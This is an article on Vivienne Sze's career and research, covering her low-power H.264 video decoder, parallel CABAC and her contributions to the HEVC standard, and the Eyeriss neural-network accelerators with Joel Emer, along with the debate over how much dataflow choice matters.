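# Vivienne Sze: career and research in energy-efficient computing and AI hardware

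## Education and the low-power video decoder, up to 2010

Vivienne Sze is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She works on reducing the energy computation uses, mostly by designing algorithms together with the chips that run them, an approach called co-design. Her best-known work is on video compression, including the HEVC standard that televisions and phones now use, and on chips that run neural networks.

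Sze earned a B.A.Sc. in electrical engineering from the University of Toronto in 2004, then an S.M. (2006) and a Ph.D. (2010) from MIT, according to the biography on the Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group's *Team* page. Her adviser for both MIT degrees was Anantha Chandrakasan, a specialist in low-power circuits. She joined his group several years before the first iPhone and worked on how to play good video on a pocket-sized device without draining its battery. In the Slice of MIT alumni profile *Vivienne Sze Helped Put Video in Our Pockets*, she says she worked on the circuits and the algorithms together because that way "you can do much better than each on its own".

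### Where a chip's energy goes

A digital chip computes by charging and discharging wires and transistor gates, each of which has a small capacitance. The energy of one operation is roughly

E = C × V²

where C is the total capacitance that switches and V is the supply voltage. Halving the capacitance halves the energy, but halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. To take an illustration, a drop from 1.2 volts to 0.7 volts leaves (0.7 / 1.2)², or about 34%, of the energy per operation. This is voltage scaling.

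Lowering the voltage also slows the circuit, because the transistors pass less current and each wire takes longer to charge. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Low-Power Techniques for Video Decoding*, Finchelstein (2009) describes the delay as growing about linearly at first, and then exponentially once the supply approaches the threshold voltage at which a transistor properly turns on. A video decoder can't simply accept this delay, because at 30 frames per second it has, on average, only 33 milliseconds for each frame.

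As a graduate student at Berkeley, Chandrakasan had worked on how to make up for the speed a circuit loses at low voltage. Chandrakasan, Sheng and Brodersen (1992) looked for the lowest supply voltage that would maintain a circuit's throughput, the work it completes per second, and changed the circuit's architecture to compensate for the lower speed. For example, two copies of a circuit running at half speed do as much work per second as one copy at full speed. If running at half speed allows the voltage to drop from 1.2 volts to 0.7, the pair uses about a third of the power, ignoring the wiring that feeds the two copies and collects their results, but it takes up more silicon area. Circuit designers at the time optimized mainly for speed and area, according to *A JSSC Classic Paper* (2021), a note on the article that ranks it as the second most cited in the history of the *IEEE Journal of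 Solid-State Circuits*.

Lowering a circuit's voltage saves energy only down to a certain level. Transistors leak a little current even when idle, and a circuit runs slower at a lower voltage, so it leaks for longer during each computation. Below some voltage, the extra leakage outweighs the saving, and the energy per operation starts to rise again. Sze's master's work aimed at the point of minimum energy in a radio receiver, before she turned to video. In *An Energy Efficient Sub-Threshold Baseband Processor Architecture for Pulsed Ultra-wideband Communications* (Sze, 2006), she ran the logic for a 100-megabit-per-second wireless link below the threshold voltage, a technique designers used for slow devices such as wristwatches.

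Sze used some of the parallel hardware to make up for the slow logic. She also added copies of the correlator, the circuit that searches the incoming signal for a known pattern, so that the receiver could lock on to a packet sooner and switch off earlier. In *An Energy Efficient Sub-Threshold Baseband Processor Architecture for Pulsed Ultra-Wideband Communications*, Sze, Blazquez and colleagues put the energy saving from the lower voltage at 68%. The thesis results came from simulations with a 90-nanometer cell library, not from measurements on a finished chip.

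Decoding video also takes energy to move data. A value in a small memory beside the computing circuits travels a short way over thin wires, but one in a separate memory chip has to cross contact pads, package pins and tracks on a circuit board. These have far more capacitance to charge, so by the same formula the trip takes much more energy. A decoder can't avoid these trips altogether, because it builds each new frame largely from earlier ones, which it must store somewhere. One frame at 720p, the smaller of the usual high-definition sizes (1280 by 720 pixels), takes 1.4 megabytes. That was too much to hold on the chip, so the decoder stored frames in an off-chip memory called the frame buffer.

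### The H.264 decoder chip

For at least the first half of her doctorate, Sze's main project was a chip that decodes H.264, then the state-of-the-art video compression standard. She built it with Chandrakasan and two of his other doctoral students, Daniel Finchelstein and Mahmut Ersin Sinangil. The fullest account is *A 0.7-V 1.8-mW H.264/AVC 720p Video Decoder* (Sze, Finchelstein and colleagues, 2009). H.264 compresses 50% better than MPEG-2, the standard then used for high-definition television, but its decoder is about four times as complex.

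The decoder works through each frame in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and every block passes down a kind of assembly line:

1. The entropy decoder unpacks the compressed bits into numbers.
2. The inverse transform turns some of those numbers into a correction for the block.
3. Motion compensation predicts the block from a patch of an earlier frame, or else spatial prediction works it out from neighboring pixels. The decoder adds the correction to the prediction.
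4. The deblocking filter smooths the visible seams between blocks.
5. The memory controller handles the traffic with the frame buffer.

The time each stage of the decoder needs varies from block to block. The entropy decoder, for example, takes 0 to 33 clock cycles, depending on how much detail the block contains. If the stages had to move in lockstep, one slow block would hold up the whole decoder, so the team put queues between them to let a fast stage run ahead while a slow one catches up. In simulation, longer queues raised throughput by up to 45%, but they also take up area and power, so the team chose queues only one to four blocks deep.

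The chip also needed duplicated units to decode 720p video at a low clock speed. A 720p frame contains 57,600 blocks, so at 30 frames per second the decoder must finish about 1.7 million blocks a second. The chip's core ran at only 14 megahertz, which leaves about eight cycles per block. With a single filter, deblocking one of the test videos took 8.9 cycles per block on average, which exceeded that limit. Using four filters in parallel for brightness, with others handling color at the same time, reduced the average to 2.9. Adding a second brightness interpolator for motion compensation, so that the two could work on alternate rows of blocks, cut its average from 4.6 cycles to 2.3. The duplicated units added about 12% to the logic area but less than 3% to the area of the whole decoder, which was mostly memory, a very small increase by the standards of the 1992 trade-off.

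This approach worked poorly for two parts of the design. The entropy decoder reads codes of varying length and can't locate the start of one until it has read the one before, so extra copies don't help much. The memory controller had a narrow connection to the frame buffer, because the team wanted to limit the number of pins on the chip, and it needed about 18 cycles per block. On a shared clock, everything else would have had to run fast too, and therefore at a higher voltage.

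Sze and colleagues gave the memory controller a separate clock and supply. It ran at 50 megahertz and 0.84 volts, while the core ran at 14 megahertz and 0.7 volts, with queues and voltage converters between them. The "0.7-V" in the paper's title refers only to the core's voltage. They estimated that the split saved 25% of the power. A third supply for the entropy decoder would have saved only about 4 percentage points more, because the core was already close to the threshold voltage, so they left it out.

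The last set of changes reduced traffic to and from the frame buffer, which would otherwise have been about 2.1 gigabits per second. Small on-chip caches removed 26% of this traffic by holding data that the decoder would need again, such as the bottom lines of pixels that the deblocking filter used for the next row. The rest of the saving came from motion compensation. H.264 allows an object to move by a quarter of a pixel, and to predict 16 pixels at such an in-between position, the decoder may have to read 81. Neighboring blocks that move together need many of the same pixels, so the chip reused them where it could, which saved another 19%. Together, these changes cut the traffic by 40%, to 1.25 gigabits per second.

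The caches needed new circuits because the standard six-transistor memory cell stops working reliably at such low voltages. Sinangil designed an eight-transistor cell that uses the two extra transistors to keep reading separate from writing.

Moving data still used more power than anything else on the chip. In a simulated breakdown of the chip's power, the logic that reads from the frame buffer used about 32% of the total, while the interpolators, which do the arithmetic of motion compensation, used about 8%.

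### What the chip achieved

Texas Instruments made the chip in a 65-nanometer process. It decoded 720p video at 30 frames per second on a measured 1.8 milliwatts. That works out to 60 microjoules per frame, or about 65 picojoules for each of the frame's 921,600 pixels.

The decoder's power consumption depended on the video. It drew 1.8 milliwatts on two of the three test clips. The third had several times as many compressed bits per second, so the core had to run faster, at 0.8 volts, and the decoder drew 3.2 milliwatts, or about 116 picojoules per pixel. Almost all the frames in each clip were predicted from earlier ones. Frames coded without reference to others give the entropy decoder much more work, and the core needed to run at 53 megahertz and 0.9 volts to decode them.

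The chip could also run at 0.5 volts, where it drew 29 microwatts at the pixel rate of 176-by-144 video at 15 frames per second. That is about 76 picojoules per pixel, slightly more than at 0.7 volts, in large part because of leakage, which made up about 28% of the power at the low setting and only about 1% at 720p.

Finchelstein states that the 1.8 milliwatts excludes the power used by the off-chip frame buffer and by the contact pads that connect the chip to the outside. This matters because the whole design is based on the idea that off-chip memory uses a lot of power. The team estimated that an ordinary memory chip would draw hundreds of milliwatts at high definition, making the decoder's own consumption almost irrelevant. With a new low-power memory, they expected the memory to draw about 1 milliwatt, for a total of about 2.8 milliwatts, or 100 picojoules per pixel. They got the 1 milliwatt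 by scaling down published figures for embedded memory, which is meant to sit on the same chip as the logic, so the estimate is probably optimistic for a separate memory chip.

Finchelstein reported in his abstract that the chip used less than a tenth of the power of previously published decoders, but those were made in older 130- and 180-nanometer processes, which need more energy for the same work. He estimated how much power those decoders would have used at 65 nanometers. Compared with the best of these estimates, the MIT chip used almost half the power at 720p and slightly more at the larger 1080p size. So the design itself cut power by roughly a factor of two at 720p, the resolution it was built for, and the newer manufacturing process accounted for most of the remaining difference.

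The decoder chip was a joint project. Finchelstein is first author of the conference talk that introduced it, *A Low-Power 0.7-V H.264 720p Video Decoder* (Finchelstein, Sze and colleagues, 2008), which also credits Y. Koken. Sze is first author of the 2009 journal article. In his thesis, Finchelstein describes Sze as "heavily involved" in designing the chip and in developing some of the caching ideas. Nokia and Texas Instruments funded the project. Sze had spent the summer of 2007 at Texas Instruments' Dallas research center, working on low-power algorithms for the next video standard. As an undergraduate, she had worked for sixteen months as a circuit designer at Snowbush Microelectronics in Toronto.

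The team presented the chip at the 2008 Asian Solid-State Circuits Conference (A-SSCC), and Sze shared that year's Outstanding Design Award. The Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group's *Principal Investigator* page lists her other student honors, including three medals from Toronto in 2004, a student design contest award in 2007 and a Texas Instruments fellowship in 2008.

Sze's doctoral thesis, *Parallel algorithms and architectures for low power video decoding* (Sze, 2010), opens with the decoder and then turns to the kind of stage that extra hardware had not been able to speed up. She redesigned CABAC, a serial entropy-coding method, so that many units could work on it at once. The thesis won MIT's Jin-Au Kong Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Prize in electrical engineering in 2011.

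## Entropy coding, Texas Instruments and the HEVC standard, 2008 to 2017

Entropy coding is the last step in video encoding. By then, the encoder has reduced each block of the picture to a short list of syntax elements, which describe how the block was predicted and corrected. Entropy coding compresses them without loss by using fewer bits for likely values and more for unlikely ones. H.264 offered two methods. The simpler one, which the 2008 decoder chip used, gives every value a code with a whole number of bits. The other, context-adaptive binary arithmetic coding (CABAC), compresses 9 to 14% better but is much harder to run fast.

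### How arithmetic coding works

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Sze, Chandrakasan and colleagues, in *Parallel CABAC for Low Power Video Coding*, use an alphabet of two symbols, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and encode the sequence A-B-B:

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 60% to A and the upper 40% to B. The first symbol is A, so it keeps 0 to 0.6.
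2. It splits this interval in the same proportions, at 0.36. The next symbol is B, so it keeps 0.36 to 0.6.
3. It splits again, at 0.504, and the last B leaves 0.504 to 0.6.

The final interval has a width of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. Any number inside it identifies the sequence, so the encoder sends one that is short in binary, here 0.1001 (0.5625 in decimal). In theory the message needs −log₂(0.096), or about 3.4 bits. The encoder uses four here, but the rounding adds very little to the length of a message with thousands of symbols.

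With odds this close to even, arithmetic coding saves almost nothing. A plain code with one bit per symbol would have needed only three bits for A-B-B. The savings come when one value is much more likely than the other. A symbol with a probability of 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits in arithmetic coding, while a code that uses a whole number of bits per symbol needs at least one.

CABAC first rewrites each syntax element as a string of binary symbols, called bins. For each bin, it picks one of more than 400 probability estimates, called contexts. The choice depends on the type of syntax element, the bin's position in the string and sometimes the values in neighboring blocks. After each bin, CABAC adjusts the estimate it used.

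### Why CABAC is hard to speed up

A decoder has to reverse these steps one bin at a time. Before it can decode a bin, it needs the interval left by the previous bin and a probability that the previous bin may have changed. Often it also can't select a context until it has the previous bin's value, and this causes the most trouble. A designer can add circuits that prepare for both possible values, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of bins, and the area and power grow with it.

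Sze and Chandrakasan (2012), in *Joint Algorithm-Architecture Optimization of CABAC*, calculated that decoding the most demanding frames H.264 allows, without spreading the work over several frames, could require processing 2.1 billion bins per second. At one bin per cycle, that requires a clock above 2 gigahertz, while an existing CABAC design they cite reached 210 megahertz. A decoder that needs all its speed also can't use voltage scaling, because lowering the voltage would slow it down.

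Sze was already working on this with Texas Instruments engineers as a student. In 2008 she, Chandrakasan, and the company's Madhukar Budagavi and Minhua Zhou presented a version of CABAC that handles two bins per cycle. It updates a context once every two bins instead of after each one, and it looks up the second bin's probability for both possible values of the first. In software tests this cut the number of cycles for an average block by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 but used 0.76% more bits. Texas Instruments' *Parallel CABAC* (2008) reached the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which co-publishes the main video standards, that April.

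### Eighty decoders at once

The thesis instead proposed Massively Parallel CABAC (MP-CABAC), which runs many decoding loops in parallel and leaves each loop unchanged. H.264 already allowed something similar, because an encoder can divide a frame into independent slices. But independent slices compress worse, because the encoder can't exploit similarities across their borders and the contexts are reset in every slice, with fewer bins to adapt to.

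Sze's syntax element partitions group the bins by type instead of by their place in the frame. One partition holds the block types, and the others hold the prediction data, the flags for blocks that contain coefficients (the numbers that encode the correction to a block), the positions of the nonzero coefficients, and their values. Each context still adapts to every bin of its type in the frame, so its probability estimates stay accurate. The partitions aren't fully independent, because a decoder needs a block's type before it can read the block's motion data. The five decoders therefore work on different blocks at the same time, with queues between them, much as in the H.264 chip.

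Partitioning raised throughput about 2.7 times and added 0.06 to 0.37% more bits, compared with about 2.4 times and 0.87 to 1.71% for three ordinary slices. Partitioning also took less silicon, because it divides up the context memory and the selection logic and duplicates only the small arithmetic decoder. The circuit grew by about 70%, whereas three slices need three complete copies.

The number of syntax element types limits the number of partitions, though, and the more partitions there are, the harder it is to give each the same amount of work. For more parallelism, MP-CABAC adds interleaved entropy slices, which are assigned rows of blocks in turn. With four slices, the first gets rows 1, 5, 9 and so on. The decoder for row 2 can start once the decoder for row 1 is a block or two ahead, so it always has the information it needs from the row above. The rest of the video decoder can process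 blocks in the same order, which avoids storing decoded symbols off the chip while they wait. Sze had published the interleaved order in 2009 with Finchelstein and Chandrakasan.

The test chip combined 16 slices with five partitions, giving 80 arithmetic decoders. *A Highly Parallel and Scalable CABAC Decoder for Next Generation Video Coding* (Sze and Chandrakasan, 2012) reports an average of 24.11 bins per cycle, 10.6 times the figure for existing H.264 designs. That is about 0.3 bins per decoder in each cycle, so most of the 80 were idle at any one time. Going from one slice to 16 added less than 5% to the number of bits. In the software tests, the most parallel setting reached 32.8 times the bins per cycle of ordinary CABAC and used 6.84% more bits.

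Texas Instruments made the chip in a 65-nanometer process. At 0.7 volts and 18 megahertz, it could decode 300 megabits per second, the highest bit rate in H.264, using 12.3 picojoules per bin. That works out to roughly 5 milliwatts. At 1.0 volt it decoded about 3 billion bins per second, enough for 4096-by-2160 video at 186 frames per second.

The tenfold advantage is hard to interpret because the other designs had to follow the H.264 standard and the MP-CABAC chip didn't. It decoded its own format, which no existing video used. The format had to become part of the next standard to be of practical use.

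### In the standards committee

The Joint Collaborative Team on Video Coding (JCT-VC), formed by video experts from the ITU and two other international standards bodies, wrote that standard, High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC). The team aimed to halve the bits H.264 needed. In *Video Coding Technology Proposal by Texas Instruments Inc*, written for the team's first meeting, in Dresden, Budagavi, Sze and colleagues (2010) argued that memory traffic and throughput were limiting the design of video chips, and that a new standard should improve both along with compression. The proposal still listed Sze and Chandrakasan under MIT.

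After her doctorate, Sze joined Texas Instruments' Systems and Applications R&D Center in Dallas. eeNews Europe reported that as many as 250 people attended the HEVC committee's quarterly meetings, and her thesis algorithm was one of hundreds of contributions. She wrote or co-wrote more than 70 documents. She was the primary coordinator of the core experiments on coefficient coding, in which participants tested competing proposals under the same conditions, and she chaired ad hoc groups on entropy coding and parallel processing.

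### What HEVC adopted

The committee began with two entropy coders, as in H.264, and ended with CABAC alone. Sze and Marpe (2014) write in *Entropy Coding in HEVC* that the simpler coder had needed so many additions to compress well that it was no longer much simpler. Every HEVC decoder, including those in phones, therefore had to run CABAC, which made its speed more pressing. The committee still kept the arithmetic-coding engine of H.264 and changed what goes into it.

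Most of the changes rely on bypass bins, which are about as likely to be 0 as 1, so estimating their probability gains nothing. CABAC skips the contexts for these bins and cuts the interval in half, and a decoder can process several of them in one cycle. HEVC moved many bins into this mode. It uses contexts for only the first two bins of a motion vector difference, down from nine in H.264, and for one or two bins of a coefficient's size, down from 14. HEVC also uses shorter bin strings for large values and places bypass bins next to each other, such as by grouping the signs of all the coefficients in a block. In the worst case, a 16-by-16 block has a third fewer bins than in H.264 and less than an eighth as many context-coded ones.

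In *A Comparison of CABAC Throughput for HEVC/H.265 vs. AVC/H.264*, Sze and Budagavi estimated how much this improved throughput on 24 test videos. They assumed a decoder that handles one context-coded bin or up to eight bypass bins per cycle, and compared the two standards at equal bit rates. In the table, "all intra" means that no frame relies on another, "low delay" suits video calls, and "random access" suits broadcasts that viewers can join partway through.

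| | All intra | Low delay | Random access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-coded share of bins, H.264 | 84.9% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Context-coded share of bins, HEVC | 68.0% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Cycles saved with one bypass bin per cycle | 6.9% | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| Cycles saved with up to eight, without grouping | 23.0% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Cycles saved with up to eight, with grouping | 31.1% | 24.3% | 25.9% |

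These are cycle counts worked out from encoded videos, not timings of real chips. At equal picture quality the saving rises to 45–52%, but that figure includes the effect of HEVC's better compression, which leaves the decoder fewer bits to read.

### Whose ideas they were

The improvements came from many companies. Sze and Marpe credit a proposal from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Germany with cutting the number of context-coded motion bins from nine to two. Sze and Budagavi proposed grouping the bypass bins of the coefficient sizes and lowering the maximum length of coefficient codes. With engineers from other companies, they proposed a shorter code for changes in the quantization step, which controls how coarsely the encoder rounds coefficients.

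Sze also proposed reducing the memory CABAC needs for motion data. To choose a context for this data, an H.264 decoder uses the motion of the blocks to the left and above, so it has to store the motion of a whole row. Sze and Chandrakasan (2011) showed in *Joint Algorithm-Architecture Optimization of CABAC to Increase Speed and Reduce Area Cost* that one bit per stored value could replace six, with at most 0.02% more bits in the video. The committee went further and stopped using the neighboring blocks for this choice. Together with similar changes by others, this reduced CABAC's row memory for video 4,096 pixels wide from 30,720 bits to 1,024.

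HEVC omits much of MP-CABAC, including its syntax element partitions. The committee also left the arithmetic engine unchanged, so it did not adopt subinterval reordering, which Sze and Chandrakasan had proposed in the same 2011 paper. An H.264 decoder looks up the size of the less likely subinterval, subtracts it from the whole interval to get the size of the more likely one, and only then compares the result with the incoming number. Swapping the order of the two subintervals lets the decoder do the comparison and the subtraction at the same time. This shortened the slowest path in a synthesized circuit by 14 to 22% without affecting compression.

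Sze and Chandrakasan write in their paper on the test chip that the committee adopted an extended version of the interleaved slices into its fourth working draft. The finished standard has wavefront parallel processing, in which each row of blocks runs two blocks behind the row above and inherits that row's probability estimates. Fraunhofer HHI's *Tools for Parallel Processing and Ultra-Low Delay Support* cites a 2011 proposal by F. Henry and S. Pateux for this tool. HEVC thus keeps the row-by-row order of MP-CABAC, but in a form that others helped to develop.

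### The book and the Emmy

The committee finished HEVC in January 2013, and Sze returned to MIT later that year. With Budagavi and Gary Sullivan, the Microsoft engineer who co-chaired the JCT-VC, she edited *High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC): Algorithms and Architectures*, which Springer published in 2014. She wrote its chapter on entropy coding with Detlev Marpe, one of the original designers of CABAC. She also went back to building decoders. *A Deeply Pipelined CABAC Decoder for HEVC Supporting Level 6.2 High-tier Applications*, by Chen and Sze, describes one designed for the finished standard's most demanding level, 8K video at 120 frames per second.

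In 2017 HEVC won a Primetime Engineering Emmy. The Television Academy gave the award to the whole JCT-VC, whose members came from about 200 companies and academic institutions, according to Microsoft (2017). Sze told U of T Engineering (2017), her old faculty, that the Emmy was "definitely icing on the cake". The faculty also reported that every distribution channel for ultra-high-definition television had by then adopted HEVC or chosen to adopt it.

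HEVC's direct successor, Versatile Video Coding (VVC, or H.266), also relies on CABAC alone for entropy coding, while the competing formats AV1 and AV2 use a different arithmetic coder, according to the video software company Fora Soft.

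## The MIT group and neural-network chips with Joel Emer, 2013 to 2026

Sze began teaching at MIT in fall 2013 with the course on digital integrated circuits. She leads the Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group, which applies co-design to machine learning, computer vision and video. She kept working on compression for several years. In 2017 she, Chandrakasan and the doctoral student Mehul Tikekar presented an HEVC decoder for wearable devices. Its main memory was built in, so it didn't need a separate frame buffer like the one left out of the 2008 chip's power figure.

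Sze's main interest was shifting from compressing video to recognizing what is in it. The Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group's *News* page lists a 2018 keynote subtitled "From Compressing to Understanding Pixels". The group's first recognition chips used hand-designed visual features. One of them, which Sze built with her students Amr Suleiman and Zhengdong Zhang in 2016, detected objects in 1920-by-1080 video at 30 frames per second while using 58.6 milliwatts. Deep neural networks, which learn their features from examples, were more accurate but needed far more arithmetic. *Building Energy-Efficient Accelerators for Deep Learning* (Sze and Chen, 2017) gives figures of 15,000 to 300,000 operations per pixel for deep neural networks and 100 to 500 for a hand-designed method.

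Sze took on this problem with Joel Emer, a computer architect at both MIT and the chip company NVIDIA, and Yu-Hsin Chen, the student who had designed the 8K CABAC decoder with her. They developed Eyeriss, an accelerator (a chip built for one kind of computation). Sze's 2014 Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for it.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

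Convolution accounts for over 90% of the computation in the networks Eyeriss was built for. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that the team used for most of its tests, requires 724 million of these multiply-and-add steps per image.

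Each step reads a weight, an input value and the running total, known as a partial sum, and then writes the new total. That makes four memory accesses per step, or 2,896 million per image. Chen, Emer and Sze (2016), in *Eyeriss*, give the energy of an access in a commercial 65-nanometer process, relative to one multiply-and-add:

| Where the value comes from | Size of the memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|
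| Register file beside the arithmetic circuit | 0.5–1 kilobyte | 1 |
| A neighboring processing element | – | 2 |
| Shared buffer on the chip | 100–500 kilobytes | 6 |
| Off-chip memory | – | 200 |

If all four accesses went to off-chip memory, they would use 800 times as much energy as the arithmetic. An accelerator therefore has to fetch each value rarely and reuse it many times while it is stored nearby.

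For example, suppose a row of three weights (w) slides over a row of five inputs (x). It produces three outputs (y):

y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃
y₂ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₄
y₃ = w₁x₃ + w₂x₄ + w₃x₅

This takes nine multiplications, and so 36 memory accesses if no values are kept near the multiplier. But there are only three weights, five inputs and three outputs, so a circuit that fetches or writes each of them once needs 11 accesses to the larger memory. If that memory is off-chip, the energy falls from 7,200 units to about 2,236, including the small amount used by 36 accesses to the register file.

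### The row-stationary dataflow

An accelerator's dataflow is the order and place in which it processes data. Earlier designs usually favored one type of data. A weight-stationary design holds a weight in place and streams inputs and partial sums past it, so nine multiplications use one weight, nine inputs and nine partial sums, or 19 values. An output-stationary design holds the partial sum in place instead and also uses 19 values.

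Chen, Emer and Sze's row-stationary dataflow gives each processing element a whole row of the filter, as in the example above, and touches 11. To slide a 3-by-3 filter over a 5-by-5 image, it uses nine elements in a 3-by-3 grid:

1. Each element keeps one filter row in its register file and slides it along one image row.
2. The first column of elements combines the three filter rows with image rows 1, 2 and 3. The second column takes image rows 2, 3 and 4, and the third takes rows 3, 4 and 5.
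3. The elements in a column add their partial sums together, which gives one finished row of the output.

The elements in each row share a filter row, and the elements along each diagonal share an image row. Real layers have many filters and input channels, such as the three colors of a photograph, so an element also interleaves several rows to reuse data it already holds.

In simulations of AlexNet with 256 processing elements and equal chip area, the alternatives used 1.4 to 2.5 times as much energy as the row-stationary design in the convolutional layers. They used at least 1.3 times as much in the fully connected layers, where every input has its own weight for every output. Those layers offer little reuse within one image, so the simulations processed 16 images together to increase it.

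### The Eyeriss chip

A second paper with the short title *Eyeriss* (Chen, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) presented the chip itself. Co-author Tushar Krishna was then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. TSMC manufactured the 4-by-4-millimeter chip in a 65-nanometer process. It had 168 processing elements in a 12-by-14 grid, each with about half a kilobyte of local memory, and a shared buffer of 108 kilobytes.

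The chip also took advantage of zeros. AlexNet replaces negative values with zero after each convolutional layer, so much of its data is zero. Eyeriss compressed the data it sent off the chip, which reduced traffic by a factor of 1.2 in the first convolutional layer and 1.9 in the fifth. When an input was zero, the processing element skipped the memory reads and the multiplication, which saved 45% of its power. The skipped step still took a clock cycle, so skipping made the chip more efficient but no faster.

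Eyeriss ran AlexNet's convolutional layers at 35 frames per second on 278 milliwatts, or about 8 millijoules per frame. Lowering the voltage saved energy here too. Near 0.8 volts, the low end of its range, the chip ran at 17 frames per second on 94 milliwatts, about 5.5 millijoules per frame. At the high end it reached 45 frames per second but used about 10 millijoules per frame. VGG-16, a much heavier network, ran at only 0.7 frames per second on 236 milliwatts, according to the 2017 journal version of *Eyeriss*. On AlexNet the chip accessed off-chip memory about once every 345 multiply-and-add steps.

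Sze and Chen compared Eyeriss with NVIDIA's Jetson TK1, a small computer with a graphics processor made in a newer 28-nanometer process. The Jetson was about twice as fast, at 68 frames per second, but its board drew 10.2 watts. It used roughly 19 times as much energy per frame as Eyeriss, or 12 times as much after subtracting the 3.7 watts the board drew when idle. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Jetson, because its power figure covers the whole board and it computed with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while Eyeriss used simpler 16-bit numbers. These speeds exclude the fully connected layers.

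According to the Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group's *Publications* page, the journal article is among the three most cited ever published in the *IEEE Journal of Solid-State Circuits*, where Chandrakasan's 1992 paper also appeared. Chen won the Jin-Au Kong thesis prize in 2018, as Sze had in 2011, and joined NVIDIA.

### Eyeriss v2 and the price of flexibility

By 2018, designers were making networks small enough for phones. The version of MobileNet in the team's tests needed 49.2 million multiply-and-add steps, about a fifteenth of AlexNet's total. But some of MobileNet's layers process each channel separately, which gives an accelerator fewer chances to reuse a value. The original Eyeriss could still assign work to most of its processing elements, but its on-chip network was designed to send one value to many places and couldn't deliver different values fast enough.

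*Eyeriss v2* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) divided 192 processing elements into 16 clusters and gave each cluster its own routers and a share of the buffer. When a layer reuses little data, the clusters can all fetch different values at once. When it reuses a lot, the routers can send one value to a row or column of clusters, or to all of them. The new elements also worked directly on compressed data, so they could skip the clock cycles that zeros would have taken.

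Eyeriss v2 processed 1,470.6 images per second and 2,560.3 per joule when running a version of MobileNet with many weights set to zero. The team compared it with the original Eyeriss design running ordinary MobileNet, after scaling the original up to the same number of processing elements and the same storage. Eyeriss v2 was 12.6 times faster but only 2.5 times more energy-efficient, so it drew about five times the power. The new on-chip network alone made MobileNet 5.6 times faster and 1.8 times more energy-efficient.

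This flexibility required ten routers in each cluster and made every element more complex, because each needed logic to find the next nonzero value. A chip built for one kind of layer wouldn't need this hardware, but much of its grid would sit idle on other layers. The team accepted the overhead because designers can't know every network an accelerator will have to run.

### Is dataflow overrated?

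A group at Stanford disputed how much the choice of dataflow matters. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2018) first called their paper *DNN Dataflow Choice Is Overrated* and later published it as *Interstellar*. They wrote a convolutional layer as seven nested loops, over the image's rows and columns, the channels and so on, and separated three decisions:

- which loops run in parallel across the grid, which they called the dataflow
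- how to cut the data into blocks that fit each memory, called loop blocking
- how large to make each memory

Many dataflows used nearly the same energy on the same hardware when each had its best blocking. Blocking mattered much more. Only 30% of the blocking schemes for one AlexNet layer came within 25% of the minimum energy. Memory size mattered too. With a 512-byte register file like the one in the Eyeriss model, 98% of accesses in convolutional layers went to that file, so it used most of the energy. Shrinking it to 32 or 64 bytes improved efficiency across AlexNet by up to 2.6 times.

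The two groups defined "dataflow" differently. Chen, Emer and Sze included what each processing element keeps in its register file, which Yang and colleagues counted as blocking. Under the Stanford definitions, some of the gap between dataflows in the Eyeriss simulations is therefore due to blocking. The factor of 2.6 also depends on the energy model. In the Stanford model, for a 28-nanometer process, reading a 512-byte register file took almost 13 times as much energy as a multiply-and-add, while the Eyeriss team had estimated that the two took about the same. With the Eyeriss ratios, a smaller file would save less energy. The finding about dataflow seems to depend less on the energy model, since the Stanford group got it with several.

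Sze and Emer don't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is *Timeloop* (Parashar, Raina and colleagues, 2019), a paper from NVIDIA, MIT and Stanford co-written by Emer and Chen but not Sze. *Timeloop* modeled Eyeriss with its single register file split into three, including small ones for inputs and partial sums, which cut energy use in convolutional layers by over 40%. Those files could be small because the row-stationary dataflow needs few inputs and partial sums at a time, so the best memory size depended on the dataflow. The real chip's local memory was divided similarly, which suggests that the Stanford baseline overstated the chip's energy use.

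Parashar and colleagues used Timeloop to compare three accelerators scaled to 1,024 arithmetic units and similar area. NVIDIA's NVDLA was faster and more efficient on most layers, while Eyeriss performed more consistently and did better on layers with few input channels. *Understanding Reuse, Performance, and Hardware Cost of DNN Dataflows* (2018), which Krishna co-wrote, likewise found that different layers favor different dataflows. All of this work supports the original argument for Eyeriss, that an accelerator must keep data close to its arithmetic units, but not the idea that a single dataflow is best.

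### Designing networks to use less energy

The group also changed the networks themselves. A common way to shrink a network is pruning, which removes weights that have little effect on the result. Researchers often judged pruned networks by the number of weights or operations left, but neither reliably predicts energy use. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold about 96% of its weights, yet they used only about 20% of the energy in the Eyeriss simulations. Pruning those layers therefore reduces the network's size much more than its energy use.

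Operation counts can also be a poor guide to energy use. For one layer of VGG-16 on an accelerator similar to NVDLA, Timeloop evaluated 480,000 mappings, which are ways of scheduling the same operations and placing their data. All of them ran within 5% of the top speed, but their energy use varied by a factor of nearly 19.

In 2017 Sze, Chen and the doctoral student Tien-Ju Yang introduced energy-aware pruning, which estimates where a network consumes energy and uses that estimate to decide what to cut. NetAdapt, which Yang and Sze developed with Google's Mobile Vision team the next year, instead generates smaller versions of a network, measures them on the phone or other device that will run them, and repeats until the network meets a limit on time or energy. It therefore doesn't need a model of the device, according to slides from the Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group (2018). Sze,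 Chen, Yang and Emer later extended the criticism to chip makers in a 2020 article subtitled "TOPS/W (Alone) Considered Harmful". TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, is the industry's usual measure of efficiency.

### Modeling tools and sparse designs

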